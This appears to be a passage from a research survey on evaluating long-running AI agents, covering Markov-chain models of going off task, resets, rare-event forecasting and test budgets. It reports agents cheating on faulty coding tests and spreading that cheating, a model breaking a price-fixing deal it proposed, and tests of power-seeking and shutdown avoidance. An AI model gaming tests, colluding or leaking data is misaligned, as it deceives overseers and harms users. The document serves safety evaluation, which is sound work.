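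A stationary distribution requires constant transition probabilities, which are rare in long deployments. Emergence World used live news and New York weather. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models run businesses in the real world, where customers and competitors change from week to week. An operator may replace the model halfway through a run, and the agent's memory keeps growing.

If the changes are slow, the process stays close to the stationary distribution for its current transition rates. For the on-task/off-task agent, the influence of any starting point halves about every 6,300 steps. If its entry rate a and exit rate b change little over several such periods, the chance of being off task stays close to the current a/(a + b). If an operator updates the model every 1,000 steps, the run never gets near any version's stationary distribution.

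Growing memory can also make the long-run prediction wrong when the ratio a/(a + b) stays constant. Suppose that the agent's notes make it switch less and less often between being on task and off task, so that its entry rate and exit rate both halve every 10,000 steps. The ratio is 91% at every step, so an evaluator who estimates the transition probabilities at any point in the run will predict a 91% chance of being off task. But the actual chance levels off at 72% if the run starts on task and 93% if it starts off task.

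This happens because the rates shrink too quickly for the starting point's influence to disappear. Added up over an endless run, a + b comes to only about 1.59, so e^(−1.59), or 20%, of that influence remains. The agents in ReLiveGym that kept their first sleep interval may be a real example of early choices persisting in this way.

Including the memory in the state keeps the transition probabilities fixed, but a growing memory, like a growing history, never repeats, so there is still no stationary distribution. An evaluator can still measure the finite-run share by running the agent for the full length several times. For changing surroundings, ReLiveGym's recorded data help because every run has the same events, but the recordings do not change in response to the agent's actions.

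### Agents that influence one another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade special code to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

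When GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. In a later experiment, Vaid gave agents a record of their teammates' submissions and varied how many cheats it contained, each labeled as accepted. When the record contained one accepted cheat, Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

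Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, that share was 12% after three rounds. Across the networks, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the others.

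A simple model shows why tests of single agents can miss this. Suppose that an agent working alone goes off task with probability 1/100,000 per step and returns with probability 1/100. It is off task 0.1% of the time. In a large group, let x be the share of agents that are off task, and suppose that their example adds 0.02x to everyone's entry rate. The share settles where entries balance exits:

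(1 − x)(0.00001 + 0.02x) = 0.01x.

This gives an x of about 50%. When nearly everyone is on task, each off-task agent draws in two others on average before it returns, so the behavior spreads. If its example added only 0.005x, each would draw in half an agent on average, and x would stay near 0.2%. An agent running alone would behave the same in both cases.

Influence also reduces how much a large group can teach an evaluator. If n agents behave independently and each outcome has variance v, their average has variance v/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The group's *effective sample size*, the number of independent agents it is worth, is therefore

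n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between agents (ρ) is only 0.1, a network of 256 agents provides less information than ten independent agents would. The effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here, so adding more agents hardly helps. An evaluator learns more from running separate networks. Similarly, the ten agents in Emergence World retaliate against each other, so they are closer to one observation than to ten.

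Agents can also influence one another in ways other than copying. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that when Andon Labs had models run competing vending machines and email one another, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A test with one machine could not have shown either the agreement or its breach.

### What a reset removes

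Resets are the simplest way to keep a long run from reaching its long-run behavior. If an operator returns the on-task/off-task agent to a clean on-task state every 500 steps, it is off task about 2.5% of the time instead of 91%. This requires the reset to remove everything that keeps the agent off task. If notes or files sometimes carry the problem over, the benefit shrinks:

| Chance that an off-task state survives a reset | Long-run share of time off task |
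|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 77% |
| 100% | 91% |

A reset that works one time in ten is still useful, because it raises the exit rate from 1/100,000 per step to about 1/5,000.

In Vaid's experiments, cheating seemed to carry over to new problems mostly through the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be chance with 168 agents in each group.

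*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that stopped making progress, and restarting them didn't help because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. The agents were trying to speed up a program for graphics chips. Their last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but they continued to a billion, repeatedly declaring their work optimal. They used no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions.

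Zhang and colleagues' system starts every agent with an empty conversation. The surrounding program stores the code and test results and gives each new agent a selection of them. On one code-optimization task, all three runs of this system beat all nine runs of three rival systems. It is unclear how much the empty conversations contributed, because the system also has an adviser that assigns experiments, and no comparison changed only whether agents kept their conversations.

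They also cite Liu, Mang and colleagues' analysis of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. One continuing agent at first improved faster than repeated fresh attempts would, but later improved more slowly. Several shorter sessions can therefore achieve more than one long session with the same total number of tokens.

Other comparisons differ on when that point comes. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that on one task, extending sessions from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, so taking the best of several 6-hour sessions was a better use of the time. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Opus 4.8 did better across 17 tasks with one 12-hour session than with the best of six separate 2-hour attempts.

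*SEAR* (2026), which tested agents that write programs to control robots, may reconcile them. It found that one long session works better when a short attempt would end before the agent's first success. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) adds that restarting helps when the time to success is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs take extremely long. Then an agent that has worked for a long time without success is less likely to succeed soon than a fresh one.

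These comparisons measure the quality of the work, so a safety evaluator should be careful with them. Taking the best of six attempts discards the five worse results, but it doesn't undo a password leak in any of the six. A reset doesn't unsend emails or restore deleted files either, so the new agent starts with a clean conversation but in the environment the last one left behind.

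## Forecasting rare behavior from few samples

A few tests are enough to notice a behavior that fills half of every run. They will almost certainly miss one that occurs in one run in a million, such as publishing a password. Yet an operator whose agents complete a million runs a year should expect about one such leak a year. If an event has a small chance p in each run, and an evaluator counts how often it happens in N independent runs, the relative error of the estimate is about

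1/√(pN).

For a one-in-a-million event, an error of 10% therefore takes 100 million runs.

Researchers have developed methods that need far fewer samples. Some extrapolate from the tests that came closest to the rare behavior, some make the behavior artificially common and then correct the estimate, and some copy the samples that have moved toward the behavior.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

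In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how a model will behave on many more queries than they test. A model that refuses a request ten times in a row may still comply once in a thousand tries, so they measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows a given behavior.

If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad response is

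1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 queries at 1/100,000 each, this is 63%, although no single query is dangerous. Often, however, a few queries carry much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues concentrate on the highest elicitation probability among n queries. They forecast it from a smaller test set:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
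2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, justifies the straight line for many distributions, provided that the ten highest scores lie far enough out in the tail. The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this illustration, the first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts:

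| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Extending the line magnifies small measurement errors. If the second measurement had been 7.5 instead of 8, the forecast for a million queries would have been 4.2%.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their base versions.

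The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, raised the average error to 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

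A smaller and more realistic test used 100 to 500 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The test closest to agent behavior used 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior on open-ended prompts.

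These forecasts extended to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set contained. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would require generating that many. Extending the line also can't detect a separate, rare type of query. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the behavior, 98% of 1,000-query tests will miss the phrase, but 86% of 100,000-query deployments will include it at least once.

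### Why drift breaks the forecast

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption. An agent can break it without any attacker, because its own actions change what it reads next.

Suppose the on-task/off-task agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking data at each off-task step and never leaks data while on task. A tester who samples steps from 50-step runs finds the agent off task in 0.24% of them. Even a perfect forecast for a million steps from such short runs gives only a 2.4% chance of a leak. In a single run of a million steps, however, the agent is off task 90% of the time, so the operator should expect about nine leaks.

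Sampling steps from longer runs would help, but neighboring steps resemble each other. The ten highest scores could all come from one bad stretch of one run, and the fitted line would then describe only that stretch.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by treating each task as a query and measuring the chance that a full-length run on it contains the event. Then only the tasks have to come from the same distribution. But estimating each chance requires repeating whole runs, and 100 runs on each of 1,000 tasks would take 100,000 runs.

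### Making the event common

*Importance sampling*, which can also correct an old agent's logs, lets an evaluator sample from a substitute distribution in which the event is common. If p(y) is the original model's probability of a response y, and q(y) is the substitute's, the estimate from N samples of the substitute is

(1/N) × the sum of Φ(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where Φ is 1 if the response shows the event and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the substitute makes every response that shows a one-in-a-million event 100,000 times as likely. The event then occurs in 10% of samples, and each occurrence counts as 1/100,000. With 1,000 samples, the relative error is 9.5%, about what 100 million direct samples would give.

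The method becomes unreliable when the substitute makes only some forms of the event common. Suppose an agent leaks data by email with a chance of 4 in ten million and through a public code repository with a chance of 6 in ten million. The substitute leaks by email half the time but through the repository only once in 100,000 samples. In 99% of tests with 1,000 samples, no repository leak appears, and the estimate is about 4 in ten million instead of the true 10 in ten million. The estimate also looks precise, because all the email leaks have the same weight. In the remaining 1% of tests, a repository leak appears with a weight of 0.06 and makes the estimate about 60 times too high. These rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates, so the estimate is correct only when averaged over many tests.

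In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found that some of their estimates of rare failure rates were far too low and others far too high. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then made insecure code common again by reversing the change in its token probabilities. For one failure with a true rate of about 1 in 8,000, samples drawn this way contained none of the insecure programs found by direct sampling, and two importance-sampling estimates were less than 2% of the true rate. For another failure, one estimate was 11 times too high.

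Reichherzer and colleagues' own method measures the failure rate at one level of amplification and how fast the rate's logarithm is changing there. It then extrapolates back to the original model, assuming that the logarithm keeps changing at the same pace. They estimated rates as low as a few in 100,000, using a batch of 1,024 labeled samples and a larger number of unlabeled ones for each estimate. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts. When the amplified samples contained nearly all forms of a failure, importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation.

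Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) create the substitute by adjusting the model's weights. Training rewards the model for moving toward the event and penalizes it for departing from its original behavior. The penalty discourages it from concentrating on a few easily found forms of the event. They tested the method on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. In most cases, the event was a given token appearing somewhere in a short text. For events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used for training.

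The individual estimates are rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true value. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. The training signal was also unusually clear, because it was the probability of the target token itself.

The substitute can also be a Markov chain. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly had the model rewrite a 100-token story from some point onward, then accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favored hard text. They chose the rule so that the chain's stationary distribution is the model's own distribution multiplied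 by a known factor, which they could correct for.

Dorman and colleagues used about 400 million tokens for each method, and the chain could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. They do not report a single figure for how much more efficient the chain was. In many of the hardest texts, the model repeated one syllable dozens of times, and it gave such texts a high probability.

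This approach works only if the chain mixes. Dorman and colleagues discarded samples from chains that had not converged, and some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran twice as long. Yang and colleagues tried the same approach on events whose probabilities they knew. The chain never reached events rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

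*Splitting* divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a run has to pass five intermediate levels before it reaches the event. The chance of the event is then the chance of reaching the first level, multiplied by the chance of getting from each level to the next. If all six chances are 1/10, the event has a probability of one in a million. An evaluator can estimate them as follows:

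1. Start 1,000 runs, and stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends. About 100 will reach the level.
2. Save those runs, and start 1,000 new ones from them, about ten copies of each. The copies share a past but continue independently.
3. Repeat this for the remaining levels and the event itself, then multiply the six measured shares.

Each measured share has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The relative variances of independent stages approximately add, so the total is 0.054 and the relative error is √0.054, or about 23%. This takes 6,000 samples, each covering only one stage. Direct sampling would need about 18 million full runs for the same accuracy.

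The calculation assumes ideal conditions, in which the samples in each stage are independent, their starting points represent all the ways of reaching that level, and every run at a given level has about the same chance of going on to the event. About 100 runs reach the first level. If only one in 100 of the runs that get there can ever lead to the event, a test will have one run that can do so on average, but 37% of tests will have none. In those tests the estimate is zero, however many samples the evaluator takes in the later stages.

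In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to models with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a particular token would be a model's top prediction for a random input, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They took the true probabilities from Wu and Hilton, who had run the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. Parulekar and Liu copied and varied the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers from which a model calculates its predictions, rather than the inputs. They set the levels by how close the token was to becoming the top prediction.

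Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token, so its estimate was zero. Splitting generally had less bias than the best competing method, which tended to overestimate the rarest events. But that method scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, as a safety evaluator might. Splitting also gave some estimates that were far too low, which they traced to the simplified distribution they used for the activations. They compare the methods' accuracy but do not give a savings factor.

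In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) copy partly written responses to estimate how often rare behavior occurs. At regular points, their program groups similar responses and gives each group, including rare ones, about the same number of copies. Each copy carries a weight, and the copying leaves each group's total weight unchanged. The final estimate is therefore correct on average with any grouping, but a bad grouping makes it noisier.

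In one test, TinyStories-33M continued a story about a girl and a cabinet, and the event was a toxic continuation, with a probability of about one in 80,000. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and Liu and colleagues repeated it 40 times:

| How the program grouped unfinished stories | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|
| By the model's internal activations at first, then by toxicity score | Up to 2.2 times |
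| By toxicity score throughout | 0.38 times |
| At random | 0.18 times |

Splitting with a poor measure of progress was worse than not splitting, because the program discarded useful stories to make room for copies of useless ones. The toxicity score did badly because the first few words of a story poorly predict whether it will become toxic.

Estimates were very noisy even with the best grouping. The standard deviation of a single estimate was 1.6 times the true probability, compared with 2.4 times for direct sampling with the same number of samples. Two other methods, which learn a substitute distribution, had standard deviations of 3.0 and 3.5 times, although 40 repeats are few for such skewed estimates.

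Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on larger models. With Llama-3.1-8B, three types of harmful response had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. If the reported ± figures are standard deviations, estimates from splitting were less than half as noisy as those from direct sampling for the rarest type and no better for the other two.

Splitting has the advantage that its samples remain useful if the definition of the event changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted as toxic, the best groupings gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value. The substitute distributions, which had concentrated on the original event, gave estimates about 60% too low.

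### When nothing signals progress

Most of these methods need a signal of how close a response is to the event before it happens. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue that such signals are usually missing, since an agent "either tries to hack a website or does not". Their benchmark therefore gives each method only a yes-or-no label for whether a response shows the behavior.

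The goal in PosteriorBench is to produce realistic examples of a rare behavior with little compute, in the same proportions as the original model produces them. To measure those proportions, Xun and colleagues generated one billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and labeled them for seven behaviors, such as profanity or the use of a Chinese character. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

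The simplest training method was to sample from the model until it had shown the behavior enough times, then fine-tune it on those examples. No training method from earlier work clearly beat this baseline, but it takes many model calls because it first has to find the rare examples by direct sampling. Writing a system prompt that encourages the behavior took far fewer calls, but it produced unrealistic examples, and using more than about 100,000 calls to choose the prompt brought little improvement. Fine-tuning needed about a million calls to match the system prompt's results.

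These results are consistent with Yang and colleagues' 800-fold savings, because their method had a detailed signal from the start. Together, the two papers suggest that the savings depend heavily on having such a signal. Xun and colleagues also found that methods with more realistic examples gave more accurate probability estimates when used for importance sampling.

In two further tests, the responses could be up to 2,048 tokens instead of 50, and another model judged whether they showed a more complicated behavior. Every method did worse, partly because small differences from the original model add up over a longer response.

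### What carries over to long runs

All of these experiments tested single responses or single tokens. Yang and colleagues and Xun and colleagues both cite the risks of agents as a reason for their work, but neither group tested agents that use tools over many steps. The mathematics applies to any random process, though long runs make the methods harder to use.

Length is the biggest problem for importance sampling, because every token multiplies the weight by another ratio. If the logarithms of these ratios are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the relative variance of the weights after T tokens is e^(0.01T) − 1, which is 0.65 for 50 tokens and nearly 500 million for 2,000. An evaluator could limit the variance by using the substitute model at only a few decisive steps, such as those where the agent chooses whether to send a file. The original model would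 generate every other step, so the ratios there would be 1.

Splitting doesn't have this problem, but it requires an exact copy of the run, including its memory, files, running programs and environment. Simulated environments and virtual machines can be copied, but not live websites or the recipient of an email. The copies also have to be able to diverge, which they can't do if the model always picks its most likely token and the environment replays a recording.

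Choosing a score for splitting is also difficult. Dhodapkar and Pishori use risk levels from safe to critical, but in their pooled data, agents at the mild level were more likely to commit a violation within five steps than agents at the critical level. A program that used these levels as stages and made extra copies of critical runs would therefore have copied the wrong ones. The program would do better to treat each type of task separately.

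The ideal score for a run is the probability that it will reach the event from its current state. An absorbing chain fitted to earlier runs roughly estimates this probability. For the working/exposed agent, it is 6.7% while working and 13.3% while exposed, so exposed runs should be copied more. Liu and colleagues' weighting method keeps the final estimate correct on average even if the fitted chain is inaccurate. But if the event never occurs in the earlier runs, the evaluator has to use a more common precursor, such as reading a password file, which will miss leaks that happen in other ways.

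Splitting can't help with events that have no warning signs, but an evaluator may still be able to estimate their probability without seeing them happen. To check their results, Yang and colleagues calculated true probabilities using the hazard, which is the chance the model gives the target token at each step. For each text, they added up the hazards until the token first appeared. On average, these sums equal the probability that the token appears.

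The same calculation could work for an agent if the event is a specific action, such as a command that deletes a database. If the probability of that command is one in ten million at each of 100 steps, adding up the probabilities from a single run gives about one in 100,000. An evaluator who only counted deletions would need about 100,000 runs to see one. The calculation requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the evaluator has to account for all the ways of writing the command.

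The forecast also depends on which states the runs visit. If nearly all the hazard comes from off-task states, short runs that begin on task will rarely reach those states. The evaluator would then have to save some runs that have gone off task and measure the hazard from there.

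## The sampling budget for a month-long deployment

Suppose an operator plans to run the on-task/off-task agent for 100,000 steps, about a month at one step every 26 seconds. As before, the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking data at each off-task step. How much testing the operator needs to do depends on what they want to know.

| Quantity | Value for this agent |
|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak during the month | 56% |
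| Finite-run share of time off task | 83% |
| Stationary share of time off task | 91% |

The chance of a leak is the right quantity when even one leak is too many. The finite-run share is better suited to harms that add up, such as wasted work. This share is an average over many possible months, and a single month typically differs from it by about 14 percentage points because one off-task stretch lasts about as long as the whole deployment. The stationary share describes much longer runs and is the hardest of these quantities to test.

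### No events in n runs

If each deployment has a chance p of a leak, the chance that n independent test runs contain none is (1 − p)^n. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley and apply it to samples of more than 30.

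To show that the risk of a leak is below 1% per deployment, an evaluator needs 300 full-length runs without a leak, a total of 30 million steps. The runs take 25 years of agent time in total, so most of them have to run in parallel. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% takes 3,000 runs, and at that scale splitting or importance sampling may take less compute.

The 95% describes the test rather than the agent. An agent with a risk of 1% or more will pass at most 5% of the time, but many agents with a lower risk will fail too:

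| True risk per deployment | Chance of 300 runs without a leak |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.03% | 91% |

An evaluator can still show a risk below 1% if the agent leaks, but needs 473 runs with one leak and 628 with two. The evaluator has to choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who plans 300 runs and extends the test to 473 after seeing one leak will pass an agent with a 1% risk about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

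The runs also have to be independent, so linked agents in a shared environment count as fewer runs than there are agents. The runs have to cover the tasks in the deployment, because 300 runs of one task measure only the risk of that task.

### When short runs can replace full ones

The evaluator could also spend the 30 million steps on 600,000 tests of 50 steps each. If none of these tests contains a leak, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the hazard of one in ten million per step. Over 100,000 steps, the chance of a leak is then at most 1%, the same as before.

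This calculation is valid only if the hazard stays constant over time. The example agent's hazard changes because the agent leaks only when it is off task. The 600,000 short tests contain about 73,500 off-task steps, so the evaluator should expect 0.7 leaks and has a 48% chance of seeing none. If there are none, the evaluator would calculate a risk below 1%, when the true risk is 56%.

Tests of intermediate length reduce this error but don't eliminate it. An evaluator who cannot do full-length runs needs other evidence about the later part of the month, such as tests that start from late states.

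### What short tests leave open about a share

Short tests have a similar weakness for measuring the share of time an agent spends off task. A million steps, split into 20,000 tests of 50 steps that all begin on task, contain about 100 entries into the off-task state. That is enough to measure the entry rate to within about 20% at 95% confidence.

But only about 2,450 of those million steps are off task, and at an exit rate of 1/100,000 they contain 0.025 exits on average, so the evaluator will almost certainly see none. By the 3/n rule, the exit rate could be anything from zero to 0.12% per step. Combined with the measured entry rate, this range allows a stationary off-task share from 8% to 100%, and an off-task share of the month from 8% to 90%. To see 100 exits in tests of this kind, the evaluator would need about four billion steps.

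Full-length runs answer the question much sooner. When the share typically varies by 14 percentage points between months, 30 runs measure the month's average share to within about 5 points. The 300 runs used to show a low risk of a leak also measure the share to within 1.6 points, so an operator who has already done them doesn't need to test the share separately.

### How many observations one long run is worth

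The evaluator could instead use the million steps for one continuous run. The run would reach the off-task state and stay there long enough for the evaluator to observe exits, but neighboring steps are so alike that most add little information.

In a two-state chain, the correlation between two observations k steps apart is λ^k, where λ is the second eigenvalue. Each observation in a long run has two others at every distance, one before it and one after. If a single observation has variance v, the variance of the average over n steps is therefore about

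(v/n) × (1 + 2λ + 2λ² + 2λ³ + …) = (v/n) × (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

Independent observations would give v/n, so the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that the run is worth, is

n × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

For the example agent, λ is 0.99989, so a million steps give as much information about the off-task share as 55 independent observations, or one per 18,000 steps. The standard error of that share is then about 3.9 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the steps as independent would report a standard error of 0.03 points, which is 135 times too small.

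The evaluator has to know λ to use this formula, but the run provides little data for estimating it. A million steps contain only about nine complete cycles of going off task and returning, so the estimated rates could easily be off by a third.

### Estimating the mixing time from one run

*Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first method for computing a confidence interval for a chain's mixing time using only the data from a single run. The method applies to finite-state chains that satisfy detailed balance.

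Their method relies on two quantities. One is the gap g = 1 − λ, where λ is now the largest absolute value among the chain's eigenvalues other than 1. The other is π*, the stationary share of the rarest state. Together they limit the mixing time:

(1/g − 1) × ln 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ (1/g) × ln(4/π*).

For the example agent, this gives a range from 6,300 to 34,400 steps, and the actual mixing time is 11,700.

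The usual error estimates for g and π* depend on g and π* themselves. Hsu and colleagues avoid this circularity by first estimating the transition probabilities. The accuracy of these estimates for a given state depends only on how often the run visited that state, however slowly the chain mixes. Hsu and colleagues then calculate g and π* from the estimated probabilities and work out how much errors in those probabilities could affect the results. The resulting interval narrows roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

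Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues proved in 2015 that a run of about 1/(π* × g³) steps is enough to estimate g to within a constant factor, which is eight trillion steps for the example agent. Their expanded 2017 paper, which has the same title, reduced the requirement to about 1/(π* × g), or 100,000 steps for this agent. Both figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so neither can be used as a sampling budget, but those omissions don't explain the difference between them.

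The improvement comes from looking at every second step, then every fourth, and so on until the state changes noticeably between observations. When λ is 0.99989, an error of 0.01 in λ can change the estimate of 1/g from 9,100 steps to 99. At every 4,096th step, the corresponding eigenvalue is 0.64, and an error of 0.01 changes the estimate of 1/g by about 3%.

An agent's work often moves in one direction, so its chain may not satisfy detailed balance. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, extended the method to such chains. They consider a chain that takes k steps forward and then k steps of the same process in reverse. This combined chain always satisfies detailed balance, so it has a well-behaved gap, and they use the k that gives the largest gap per step. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2022), in *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible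 Markov Chains*, proved that the required run length is again about 1/(π* × g), where g is now the largest gap per step.

In *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory*, Wolfer (2019) estimates the mixing time without first estimating a spectral gap. The method measures how much closer two different starting distributions become as the chain runs, and it doesn't require detailed balance.

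These results all assume that the labels form a Markov chain and that the transition probabilities stay fixed during the run. If a label such as "off task" covers two different conditions, the interval can be narrow and still describe the wrong process.

### Regions that a run never enters

A single run can't show how an agent behaves in a state the run never reached. Hsu and colleagues prove this with two chains, each with a common state and a rare state. Both chains move from the common state to the rare one with the same small probability q, and they differ only in how quickly they leave the rare state. A run that starts in the common state and lasts fewer than 1/(4q) steps has at least a 75% chance of never leaving it, in which case both chains produce the same data. Any method of estimating the gap will therefore be clearly wrong at least 3/8 of the time for at least one of the chains.

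A longer test is less likely to miss a rare state, but there could always be a rarer one. Suppose an agent has a one in 100 million chance per step of entering a trap that it never leaves. Its long-run share of time in the trap is 100%, but a test of 30 million steps has a 74% chance of never finding the trap.

But the chance of entering this trap during a month-long deployment is only 0.1%. If 300 full-length runs never enter a region, the 3/n rule limits the chance that the deployment will enter it to 1%. The region's expected share of the month is therefore also below 1%. The same data put no limit on the region's long-run (stationary) share, so an operator has good reason to estimate behavior over the month instead.

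The confidence intervals only partly protect against missed states. If the evaluator listed a state that the run never visited, the interval stays too wide to be useful, which is at least a warning, but a state that nobody listed has no effect on the interval.

### Starting from saved states

An evaluator can learn about a known state without waiting for the agent to enter it. Wolfer and Kontorovich write that being able to restart a chain from any chosen state "considerably simplifies the estimation problem". For an agent, this means saving a run while the agent is off task and continuing many copies from that point. Like splitting, this requires exact copies.

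For the example agent, about 1 million on-task steps contain 100 entries into the off-task state, and about 10 million off-task steps contain 100 exits. Each rate then has a standard error of 10%, and the ratio of the entry rate to the exit rate, which is 10, has a standard error of about 14%. The stationary share of off-task steps is therefore between roughly 90% and 92% within one standard error, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 93%.

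One continuous run of 11 million steps would be no less accurate. It would spend about a million steps on task and 10 million off task, and so contain the same numbers of entries and exits. Its effective sample size is 605, which gives the same standard error. The benefit of saved states is that the copies can run at the same time. Full-length runs can run in parallel too:

| How the evaluator uses 11 million steps | Time needed | Standard error, stationary share | Standard error, share of the month |
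|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous run | 9 years | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,100 copies of 10,000 steps from saved states | 3 days | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 110 full-length runs that begin on task | 1 month | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |

If the operator can wait a month, full-length runs are better. Their average directly gives the share of the month the agent spends in each kind of state, even if there are more than two kinds. Saved states are useful when the operator needs an answer within days, or when a full-length run would take a year.

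The evaluator can also divide the steps between the two states more efficiently. The accuracy of each estimated rate depends on the number of events, and the best division makes the number of steps in each state proportional to one over the square root of its rate. Here that is about 2.1 million on-task and 6.6 million off-task steps, which give the same accuracy as the original 11 million with a fifth fewer steps.

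How the evaluator chooses the saved states matters more than this. The agent described earlier is usually distracted for about 100 steps when it goes off task, but is sometimes entrenched for about a million. If the evaluator saves each run just as it goes off task and follows the copies for 10,000 steps or until they return, the measured exit rate will be about 0.083% per step. That rate implies a stationary off-task share of 11%, but the true share is 91%.

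However, nearly all the exits in the data would come within the first few hundred steps off task, with almost none after that. An evaluator should plot the exit rate against the time already spent off task. If the rate falls, the evaluator should also save states from late in off-task stretches and estimate their exit rate separately.

### Comparing runs from different starts

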